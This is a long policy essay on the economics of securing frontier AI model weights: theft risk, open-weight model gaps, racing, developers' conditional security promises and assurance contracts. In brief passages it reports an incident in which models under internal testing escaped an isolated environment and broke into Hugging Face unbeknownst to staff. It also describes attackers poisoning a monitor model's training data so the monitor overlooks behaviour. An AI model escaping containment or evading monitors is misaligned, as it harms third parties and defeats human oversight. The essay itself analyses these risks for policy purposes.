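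Hidden precautions can greatly benefit others. Kunreuther and Heal cite a study by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt of LoJack, a concealed device that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had it, so it made stealing any car riskier. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more LoJack was up to 15 times its cost, while owners who installed it received less than 10% of the total benefit.

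A developer's controls include both visible and hidden kinds. An attacker outside the company cannot easily see how it monitors its staff or limits outgoing data, and may discover these controls only after breaking in. A published security grade or a well-known isolated data centre is visible, more like bars on a window. Developers acting alone may therefore prefer measures they can advertise over hidden ones that work just as well. Shavell's analysis fits AI less well in one respect, because there are only a handful of leading developers. Each is a large share of the worthwhile targets, so a single developer's security can affect how much attackers invest in attacks.

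### Which version fits AI?

The two versions differ most in how the first upgrade affects everyone else. It saves the rival 18 in one version, but in the other it saves the rival nothing or leaves it worse off. Which version is more realistic depends on how attackers behave, how similar the models are and who bears the losses.

The attackers that matter most above SL3 are states, and a major state does not have to choose between targets. Mehta reports that reviews found both OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerable to state-backed hackers, so a state has reason to try both. If it tries the easier developer first and moves on to the other after a failure, the chance of theft after one upgrade is still 0.46, as in the first set of numbers. A small criminal group with the time and money for only one attempt is closer to the second version, but a developer at SL3 can probably stop most such groups.

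Strong defences may not persuade a state to stop attacking. In Varian's simple contest between one defender and one attacker, the side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit prevails. If the defender has the lower ratio, it does just enough to make the attacker give up. If the attacker does, the defender has to make its greatest possible effort and the attacker keeps attacking. A government that regards a frontier model as a strategic prize will tolerate very high costs before giving up.

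Several attackers may also benefit from the same theft, for example if the thief publishes the weights. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a group of defenders who are only as strong as their weakest member against a group of attackers who need only one success. A single attacker can do the work while the rest free-ride, so collective action is easier for the attackers than for the defenders.

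The assumption that attempts succeed or fail independently is less plausible, because success depends largely on the attacker's ability. Suppose ability is all that matters, so that 10% of attackers can defeat strong security, 40% can defeat weak security, and anyone who can defeat the first can also defeat the second. An attacker who tries both developers then has a 0.40 chance of succeeding at least once if neither or only one has upgraded, and a 0.10 chance if both have. An attacker who makes a single attempt at the weakest target has the same chances. RAND's scale ranks attackers by ability, which lends some support to this model.

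The truth is probably in between. Luck plays some part, since an attacker may find a careless employee at one company but not at the other. The developers also have different software, suppliers and staff, so a technique that works against one may fail against another. In the example, the first upgrade is probably worth between 0 and 18 to the rival, and the second between 27 and 30. This makes AI security a weaker-link good in Arce and Sandler's sense.

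Displacement is a smaller problem when one model would do more harm than the other if stolen. Suppose that the leader's model would do 100 of harm and the follower's 50, and that an attacker with one attempt picks the target with the higher expected harm. If both developers are weak, the attacker tries the leader, for an expected harm of 40. If the leader upgrades, the expected harm is 10 from an attempt on the leader and 20 from an attempt on the follower, so the attacker switches and the expected harm falls to 20. With equally harmful models, it would have stayed at 40. If the follower's model would do only 20 of harm, the attacker does not switch, and the leader's upgrade alone cuts the expected harm from 40 to 10.

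A thief gains almost nothing by stealing a model that is no better than those anyone can download. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that observers widely put downloadable models three to six months behind the leading closed ones. The weakest link that matters is therefore the least secure developer among those clearly ahead of the downloadable models. There may be only a few such developers, but if Brundage is right that no company leads its closest competitor by more than a few months, their models are similar enough for displacement among them to matter.

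A theft probably also harms the rival about as much as the victim, at least when the thief is a foreign state. The victim can go on selling access to its model, so the damage comes mainly from what the thief does with the copy. If the state passes the copy to developers in its own country, every American developer loses part of its lead over them, whichever company the weights came from. Some losses, such as embarrassment, lawsuits and lost customers, fall on the victim alone, but only if the theft becomes public. Because this private part of the loss is small, the developers have less reason to race each other to avoid being the easiest target, and overspending of the kind described above seems unlikely. Even if it happened, the public would benefit, because the chance of a theft falls from 0.40 to 0.10 in that example.

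Much of the harm falls on people outside the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by international experts, points out that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give a model's developer reason to be careful with it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Perrigo reports that OpenAI's employees did not direct the attack and did not know about it for several days. Nobody stole any weights from OpenAI, but the incident shows that another company can be harmed when a developer fails to contain its own systems.

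Car theft is a rough parallel for losses that the owner does not bear. Field, at the British Home Office's research unit, put the cost of car theft in the United States in 1985 at $6 billion, or about $45 per car. On this estimate, spending a few hundred dollars per car on built-in security would have been worthwhile for society. Owners had little reason to spend the money because most of the cost of theft reached them only indirectly, through insurance premiums and public spending. Field wanted the government to require such security in every car. Car owners at least pay part of the total through insurance, whereas a developer may pay nothing for the harm a foreign state does with a model stolen from that developer.

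Google DeepMind describes its own position in similar terms. When it recommended security levels for its models in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), it called the security of advanced AI a "collective-action problem" and said that one company's measures lose much of their social value unless the whole field applies them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also calls the safety and security of frontier models a global public good.

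How much value an upgrade loses when other developers are weak depends on how many developers there are and how the attacker chooses targets. In the two-developer example with independent attempts, an upgrade is worth 27 next to a strong rival and 18 next to a weak one, a loss of a third. With five developers, it is worth 19.7 if the other four are strong and 3.9 if they are weak, a loss of about 80%. If the attacker goes only for the weakest target, the upgrade loses all its value. Google DeepMind's statement that the value will be "significantly reduced" fits the first two cases but understates the third. A company that has to justify its own pace of investment has some interest in stressing this dependence on others, but the arithmetic supports it under all of these assumptions.

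It is harder to tell whether developers face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because that depends on how burdensome the security measures are, and no developer has published how much the strictest controls affect its productivity. The answer probably differs from one measure to another. Narrow interfaces that let staff use a model without copying its weights add little burden, and a developer has reason to build them whatever its rivals do. Some SL4 measures may be in the middle range, where a developer would accept them if it were confident that its rivals were doing the same. The daily restrictions of SL5 are more likely to be in the range where each developer would rather leave the burden to the others, or above it, where developers would not choose them even together and only preventing losses to the public could justify them.

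## Would it be good for every developer to become more secure?

The calculations so far count every theft as harmful and every security upgrade as a gain. Most people who write about AI security would agree, but they differ over how far upgrades should go. A few think very strong security could make the race between developers more dangerous.

### Time for safety work

AI Lab Watch's case for every developer improving its security rests on models that speed up AI research. Its example is a model that helps a company as much as making its employees ten times faster would. The blog guesses that this would triple the overall pace of AI progress, since research also needs computing power. The first developer to build such a model might want to slow down and test its systems. But if rivals can steal the model at once, they speed up too, and the developer "can't prioritize safety much without getting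 outraced". The blog therefore considers SL3 and SL4 very inadequate for such models. It thinks developers need to be able to switch to SL5, but don't need to operate at that level yet.

A forum debate among AI safety researchers produced a numerical version of this argument. Developer X has a model that automates 90% of its research, and at full speed it could reach a far more capable one in eight months. Rival Y has a fifth of X's computing power. If Y steals the model, it will probably need 40 months to reach the same point, but X cannot rule out that Y will need only five, so X has reason to hurry. If Y cannot steal the model, it needs at least 12 months to build its own, so X has at least 12 + 5 = 17 months for work that takes eight. X can then use more than half of its computing power for safety and still finish first, and it has time to negotiate with Y.

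The extra months are useful only if someone uses them well, and X might spend them on products or on gaining power in secret. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a member of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, adds that even if no one could steal the leader's models, other Western and perhaps Chinese groups would probably build human-level AI themselves within a year. The author thinks that only strong intervention by the American government could then stop such systems from spreading. On this view, security gives governments and developers a limited time to act.

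### Is near-perfect security possible or necessary?

Brundage half-jokingly calls people "security doomers" if they think that nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage takes their reasons seriously. Iran went to great lengths to protect its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and Israel and the United States sabotaged it anyway. An attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose among many ways in.

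Brundage answers that developers should concentrate on protecting the weights of their most capable models, rather than aim for perfect security or try to guard most training secrets, which would be too costly. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up a few terabytes, which is too much to steal quickly, and few people need direct access to them. Brundage compares them to the private cryptographic keys that secure websites depend on. Some of these keys would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people use the system.

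Brundage's goal is to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. This becomes harder as models get more expensive. The attacker that RAND's SL5 is meant to stop can spend up to $1 billion, about what the Natanz attack reportedly cost. If a model costs $3 billion to recreate, stealing it for $1 billion saves the thief $2 billion. If the thief could get a good enough imitation for $100 million by distillation, a much lower level of security would make theft a waste of money.

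AI Lab Watch disagrees with any plan that stops short of SL5, because it thinks most of the benefits of security come only at that level. The Apollo essay gives a good reason to value partial security too. A major state that steals a model has a motive to guard its copy, because it doesn't want terrorists or its own enemies to get it. Stopping each additional class of attacker therefore reduces the number of parties likely to end up with the model, so moving from SL3 to SL4 would be worth something even if SL5 proved impossible.

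Brundage's neglect of training secrets is riskier, because a rival could use them to train a comparable model cheaply. Brundage replies that these secrets are valuable only to someone with a lot of computing hardware, which governments can partly control. Leaving most secrets lightly guarded therefore relies on those controls working.

### Does stronger security encourage racing?

Secure weights make winning a race more valuable, which gives each developer more reason to hurry. If the loser can steal the winner's model, the winner's advantage is brief. Suppose winning is worth 100 more than losing when only the winner has the model, and no more than losing once the loser has a copy. If the loser has an 80% chance of stealing it, winning is worth only 20 more on average. Security that cuts this chance to 10% raises the difference to 90.

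Security also hides a rival's progress. A government that thinks there is a 30% chance its rival is ahead, and fears that possibility, will probably speed up its own programme. The rival notices and does the same. Some participants in the forum debate therefore think the most stable arrangement may be for the major powers to be able to obtain each other's models. They compare this to the Cold War, when knowing the size of the other side's nuclear arsenal reduced the pressure to build more.

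The comparison with counting a rival's missiles is weak in one respect, because copying a rival's model also gives a developer a model it can use, which speeds up work on its next one. Inspections or limited access could also provide reassurance without the copying, although it is hard to be sure that a rival has shown its best model.

The better reply is that a government will probably insist on extreme security for models this important sooner or later, so the practical choice is whether to have it before or after the decisive model exists. Suppose a developer with weak security builds a model that greatly accelerates research, and China copies it. The American government then imposes extreme security on the developer. Later models are secure, so winning is again very valuable, but the developer and China are now much closer together, and both have a model that speeds up their research.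 If the developer had been secure from the start, it would have had a longer lead and a stronger position in negotiations.

Sceptics answer that an unprepared developer would have to stop work to install the protections, and that the pause might be useful. But a developer in a close race might keep working without them. If it did stop, it would probably stop at the wrong time, since a pause is most useful once the developer has a very powerful model to study.

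So far, fear of theft seems to have done little to discourage companies from racing. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic, both reportedly vulnerable to state hackers, has slowed down for fear that a state might steal its work. The fear may deter governments more, since they care more about who has the strongest model than about next year's revenue. The racing argument is therefore a more convincing reason to avoid late security than to avoid security altogether.

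### Safety research and outside scrutiny

The Apollo essay argues that strict security may slow safety research even more than other research. Trying out new kinds of safety training, or looking for holes in the system that monitors a model, requires many people with broad access to the most capable model. Under strict security, researchers would have less help from the newest models and might be unable to take large amounts of data out of the protected network, because the data could reveal too much about the weights. This would especially hinder interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model.

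Suppose the controls slow ordinary research by 20% and safety research by 30%. The company then does about an eighth less safety work for each month's worth of capability progress (0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875). In the forum scenario, however, security gives developer X 17 months instead of an eight-month sprint. At 70% of full speed, that is enough time for about 12 months' worth of safety research, 50% more than X could do in the sprint. The slowdown is worth accepting if X uses the extra time for this research, but if X reaches the next model just as quickly anyway, the slowdown only reduces its safety work. The essay supports strict security despite these drawbacks, calling them "a minimal price to pay" for developing a technology that might cause extreme harm.

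Secrecy can also prevent outsiders from noticing problems, as with the caveats that Anthropic blacked out in its August report. Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, testified to a Senate committee about Chinese theft of American technology. Toner warned that companies must not use protecting intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that helps governments and the public understand AI's risks.

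Developers can often avoid this conflict, because the public needs to know what a model can do, how it behaved in tests and what has gone wrong, while a thief wants the weights and the methods behind them. For example, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that, if AI systems could rapidly improve themselves to a catastrophic level, developers should be able to stop people and AI systems from stealing their critical software, and should also quickly tell their home governments about any catastrophic risks that emerge. The conflict is sharper for details of the security controls themselves, but auditors could examine those in confidence.

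### How far behind are open-weight models?

Protecting weights may achieve little if anyone can soon download an equally capable model. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, and distillation helps them catch up with leading American developers. Estimates of the gap differ partly because they measure different things.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. It trailed by nearly seven months on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an index of cyber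 tests compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Other studies cover general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open-weight model's score. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy think tank IAPS, give broader estimates.

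Chris Meserole reports the steepest fall in the American lead over foreign models. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports his testimony that distillation had helped to shrink the lead. His figures do not appear in the main text of *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the written testimony he submitted to a House subcommittee in June, so it is hard to tell how the forum measured the lead.

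| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Just Security, on Meserole's testimony | Foreign and American models | 4 to 6 months, down from 12 to 18 |
| IAPS, 2026 | Chinese open models and the American frontier | About 8 months |
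| AISI, earlier report | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 to 8 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open model and closed models, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open model and closed models, general ability | 177 days |

The newest result suggests that the gap in hacking ability has stopped shrinking for now. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that the gap had broadly held since July. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The model did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks.

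A general score can hide a larger gap in dangerous skills. Raschka puts Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 only 95 days behind at its launch. But Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% on a British and American hacking test, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

### What a short gap does to the value of security

If open-weight models catch up with a stolen model after five months, the theft gives the thief a five-month head start. Suppose that the loss of 100 in the earlier two-developer example came from a 12-month head start, and that the loss is proportional to the length of the head start. With a five-month head start, each developer loses about 42 from a theft. The first upgrade then saves each developer 7.5 instead of 18, the second 11.25 instead of 27, and the two together 18.75 instead of 45. At a cost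 of 22 each, the developers would gain by upgrading together if the head start were 12 months, but not if it were five, even with a binding contract. The public might still gain.

This calculation probably understates the value of protecting the most important models. If AI triples the pace of research, as AI Lab Watch guesses, a five-month head start equals 15 months of progress at the old pace. The published gaps are also measured from a closed model's public release. A developer may have used the model internally for months before that, and outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot query. If a thief took a model three months before its release, the head start would be eight months instead of five. A spy who stays inside a developer's network can take each new model as it appears and keep level with the leader for as long as the access lasts.

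The gap between American and Chinese developers depends partly on security. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own talent, data and chips from what they get through distillation, espionage, smuggled chips and other American sources. They ask how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, they would slow down too, and blocking the copying would lengthen the American lead. If Chinese developers don't depend heavily on copying, the gap would close quickly.

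The evidence on this is mixed. According to Just Security, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the result of distillation also depends partly on how many outputs the copier can collect and how much computing power it has. Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate the effect of distillation, and expects some attackers to still want the actual weights.

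A short gap reduces the harm from sabotage much less than the harm from theft. A free model of equal ability is a good substitute for stolen weights, but it is no use to an attacker who wants to plant a hidden behaviour in the model that a developer's customers and engineers rely on. The damage from sabotage depends on who trusts the model, however common its abilities are. If the loss from sabotage is 50 whatever the gap, it accounts for a third of the total loss at stake when the gap is 12 months (50 of 150) and more than half when the gap is five months (50 of about 92).

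Sabotage also requires different defences from theft. An isolated network can protect the weights by blocking large outgoing transfers, but it must still let in large amounts of training data. The Apollo essay describes an attacker who slips examples into the training data of a monitor, a second model that checks the main model's outputs, so that the monitor overlooks certain behaviour. Its author expects this to be much easier than stealing weights from a reasonably secure developer, though fewer attackers may want to do it. A developer that trusts its main model might run fewer checks and be more exposed. Writing all software in-house avoids tampered outside code, but more flaws go unnoticed because fewer people use the software.

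A short gap also makes secrecy less harmful to outside research. AISI points out that some safety research requires access to weights, and independent researchers can do that research on open-weight models that are only months behind the leaders.

### Which level would each side accept?

AI Lab Watch wants developers to be able to operate at SL5 by the time models make their staff about ten times faster. Brundage wants very strong protection, but only for the weights of the most capable models. The Apollo essay accepts the delays that SL5 would bring, and still values security short of it. SL3 keeps models from criminals but not from major states, so people who worry about racing have little reason to oppose it. Those who want the great powers to have access to each other's models would presumably stop at SL3. Someone who thinks open-weight models have made theft unimportant could also settle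 for SL3 against thieves, with stronger protection against tampering.

Experts disagree about how well security measures would work, which makes these positions harder to compare. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought its SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Testing a finished high-security system with realistic attacks would help show who is right.

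Anthropic's isolated test environments could provide evidence on the slowdown, especially if the company measured the delay to safety research separately. A large extra delay to safety research would favour Brundage's narrower target. The effect of cutting off copying is harder to isolate. Moonshot's open-weight model matched the invitation-only Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks after about five months. This is only weak evidence that restricted access does little to widen the gap, because Moonshot could have learned from the more widely available Fable 5 instead.

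No test can show in advance whether a developer would use a secure lead to improve safety. AI Lab Watch suggests that companies state publicly what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and admit when they fall short of it. Outsiders could then at least see how much of the shortfall a company attributes to its rivals.

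## Can a developer promise to upgrade if its rivals do?

Anthropic already publishes something close to the statement that AI Lab Watch wants. Since February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has listed what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals alongside what it thinks every frontier developer should do. In early December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current.

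The two lists differ sharply on security. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's SL4 for models that could stand in for the few experts able to design a new chemical or biological weapon, and for AI that could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams. For the weapons-capable models, Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, its present standard, which does not cover state attackers or sophisticated insiders. For the research-automating AI, it lists several projects but no security level. It hopes to spread the industry recommendations through example, technical work and lobbying, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

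### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluator METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed its early warning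 threshold.

Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. If more computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times as effective in a year, two years' progress in one would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

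Anthropic thinks that, at this threshold, every frontier developer should be able to argue strongly that theft of its weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a leading state backed the thieves. The developer should be able to argue the same about malicious insiders, including its chief executive. It should also have good evidence that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

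Anthropic's own obligations are more modest. It has promised to complete ambitious research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, and to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats. It will also test its models' alignment systematically, improve its internal search for ways around its safeguards, and publish the results with at least one outside review. It could do all of this without reaching SL4, so even if the threshold is met, no developer, including Anthropic, is obliged to reach that level. But it has also promised to discuss in its risk reports whether it meets the industry standard, so readers should at least learn of a shortfall.

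### Developers that need not guard against each other

SL4 is Anthropic's estimate of the security needed under present conditions, not a fixed requirement. Anthropic wants security to match the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime", so developers that follow the same rules would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Presumably this is because a member that stole a model would have to protect it, and limit its use, as carefully as the owner did. The owner would still lose commercially, but the theft would be less dangerous for everyone else.

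Each new member would then remove one possible attacker, and the remaining attackers might be weaker. A regime among American companies would lower the required security level only a little, because the attackers that matter most above SL3 on RAND's scale are foreign states. A regime that China's developers and government also obeyed could lower it considerably. If the strongest attacker outside the regime were a criminal syndicate, SL3 would be enough.

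A member could break the rules after the others have relaxed their defenses. A developer would therefore be wise to treat other members as threats until there was evidence that the regime could catch violations. This saving would probably come late, so it is not a good reason to expect common rules to be cheap at the start.

### Anthropic's three promises about competitors

An appendix to the policy contains three conditional commitments, which are published promises that take effect only if rivals meet a stated condition. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

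- **Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as long as necessary, unless it comes to believe that it no longer has a significant lead.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection. It will delay development until it can.
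- **General upleveling.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better protection, and it could adopt the same protection for similar effort or less, it will make a significant effort to match it. It does not promise to delay development.

The promise for when Anthropic leads probably does not apply now. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to get clear evidence that no rival is close. The promise to match careful competitors does not seem to apply either, since Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet keep out state attackers. That leaves upleveling, which could apply whenever a rival does something better at a reasonable price, but does not include a delay.

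The promise to match careful competitors comes closest to what is needed in an assurance game, where each developer wants to upgrade only if the others do. But if every developer made an identical promise, they could all keep it either by having strong security or by waiting for one another, because the promise takes effect only after all the relevant competitors have acted. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition holds and will have to use its own judgement. A company that doesn't want to delay could therefore decide that the evidence is too weak to require it.

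Anthropic recently went further than these promises. It postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purpose was to better secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead, which is a lot for a company to give up alone, if the delay is real. A reader of StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages anyway. Another reader answered that staff would probably expose a fake pause. Neither could check whether the pause was real, and a rival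 deciding whether to follow has the same difficulty.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that one company's example can lead others to improve, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a new recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This pressure could improve security that outsiders can see, but it is likely to do less for hidden controls, and strict security could even repel recruits.

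### Promises that let security sink

A developer can compare itself with its best rival or its worst one. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to the risk their models add relative to competitors' models. A company could use such a clause to lower its protections when a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

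Anthropic's clauses of this kind grew broader over time. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. From October 2024 it could loosen them if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic would also press the American government to regulate.

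In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its requirements if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but could still adjust a model's security level if similar public models had weaker security. Under version 3.1 of its framework, it can likewise accept security that matches that of similar models.

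| Promise | Rivals it depends on | Likely direction for security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026, matching careful competitors | All with highly capable models | Up to their level |
| Anthropic, 2026, upleveling | Any one with a better, affordable measure | Up, with no promised delay |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | One that passes a threshold with weaker protections | Possibly down |
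| OpenAI, April 2025 | One with a dangerous model and weaker safeguards | Possibly down, but not to the rival's level |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Those with similar models | Up or down to match |

A clause that permits weaker security assumes that the developer's own protection no longer makes much difference. In the earlier two-developer model, whether that is true depends on which targets the attacker tries. Suppose a developer with strong security lowers it to match a weak rival's. If an attacker tries both developers and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft rises from 0.46 to 0.64. If the attacker tries only the weaker target, the chance stays at 0.40. A developer would need to know which case applied before it could safely relax its security.

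Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make such judgements. A company has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's protections are weaker, and that relaxing its own protections would not add much to the total risk. Even assessing its own model is hard. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold for stronger protection. Rivals may also keep their safeguards confidential, especially in security. The errors that worry Williams and colleagues don't cancel out, because overestimating the danger of a rival's model and underestimating its protections both give a company an excuse to relax.

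They also warn that two AI models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone. The two-developer model leaves this out, since it assumes that a second theft does no further harm. In reality, a thief who already has one developer's model might gain a good deal from another's, so the second developer has a reason to keep its security strong.

Their most serious objection is that small changes can accumulate. In the earlier example, if five developers with strong security switch to weak security one at a time, the chance of at least one theft rises from 0.41 to 0.61, 0.74, 0.83, 0.88 and finally 0.92. The first switch adds about 20 percentage points and the last only about four, so each developer can claim with more justification than the one before that its own decision hardly matters. OpenAI's condition that it stay above the weaker rival limits the fall, but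 security could still settle just above the level of the least careful developer.

Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor has had more fatal accidents. European transport regulators do use a relative standard, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. A relative standard can therefore improve safety, provided it uses good performers as the benchmark and an outside body enforces it.

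### Was Anthropic right to give up its unconditional promise?

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, contained a stronger promise than any clause in the table. According to GovAI, the company promised to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and GovAI's assessment of the rewrite was mixed. Dropping it could matter beyond Anthropic, because GovAI notes that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

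Anthropic defends the policy change by arguing that pausing alone would let less careful rivals set the pace and leave it unable to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy, but it considered the situation likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also says the rewrite was meant to keep what had worked and make the company more open about its decisions. It now has to publish goals and grade its own progress towards them.

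The defence is persuasive for measures that cost a developer far more than it gains by adopting them alone. A promise to adopt such measures whatever its rivals do is hard to believe, because the developer will want to change the promise when it has to pay for them. Anthropic may have changed a promise for this reason in May 2025, when it adopted a narrower definition of insiders just as its ASL-3 standard came into force. But the defence does not justify avoiding cheaper measures that a developer should adopt regardless of its rivals, and the six-week delay suggests that Anthropic can do more than it was willing to promise.

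Under its current policy, Anthropic can still justify continuing partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it makes this argument while it considers the industry's total risk high, it must describe how its protections compare with those of its competitors, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must both approve the risk report. These procedures make it harder for security to decline unnoticed, but they do not set a minimum level of security.

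### A pledge that binds once enough developers sign

Under an assurance contract, nobody has to go first. Each party signs a promise that takes effect only when enough others have signed. Some treaties work similarly. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, could come into force only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

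In the two-developer model, suppose an upgrade costs 30. This is just inside the range of a prisoner's dilemma.

| Who upgrades | One developer's total cost |
|---|---|
| Both developers | 19 + 30 = 49 |
| Only this developer | 46 + 30 = 76 |
| Only the rival | 46 |
| Neither | 64 |

A developer that upgrades first risks paying 76. If it signs an assurance contract instead, it pays 49 if the rival signs and 64 if the rival does not, the same as without the contract, so signing can only help. But the contract has to bind both parties, because at this price each would save 3 by breaking it while the other kept it. At the earlier price of 22, the contract would hardly need a penalty.

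With more developers, the number of signatures required becomes important. In the earlier example of five equal developers, with an upgrade cost of 30, each bears a cost of about 92 if nobody upgrades and 71 if all five do. If the contract takes effect with only four signatures, the four signatories each bear 91, while the fifth, which doesn't upgrade, bears 61. Signing would then save each signatory only about 1 compared with no upgrades, and every developer would prefer to be the one left out. Requiring all five signatures avoids this, because if one developer refuses to sign, nobody upgrades and its cost stays at 92.

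Requiring everyone's signature gives each developer a veto, though, and a developer that cared little about theft might use it to demand concessions. The list of required signatories should therefore be short, perhaps limited to developers whose models are clearly ahead of any downloadable model. The contract would also need a rule for newcomers, such as a fixed period in which to join. Otherwise the arrival of a single new competitor could release everyone from their promises.

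Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has some elements of such a contract. To make it a full contract, the company would have to replace "overall risk reduction posture" with named measures, list the competitors that count, set a date, and let an outside party decide whether the condition is met. Rivals would also need evidence of each other's security, from auditors or from hardware that can prove what it is running.

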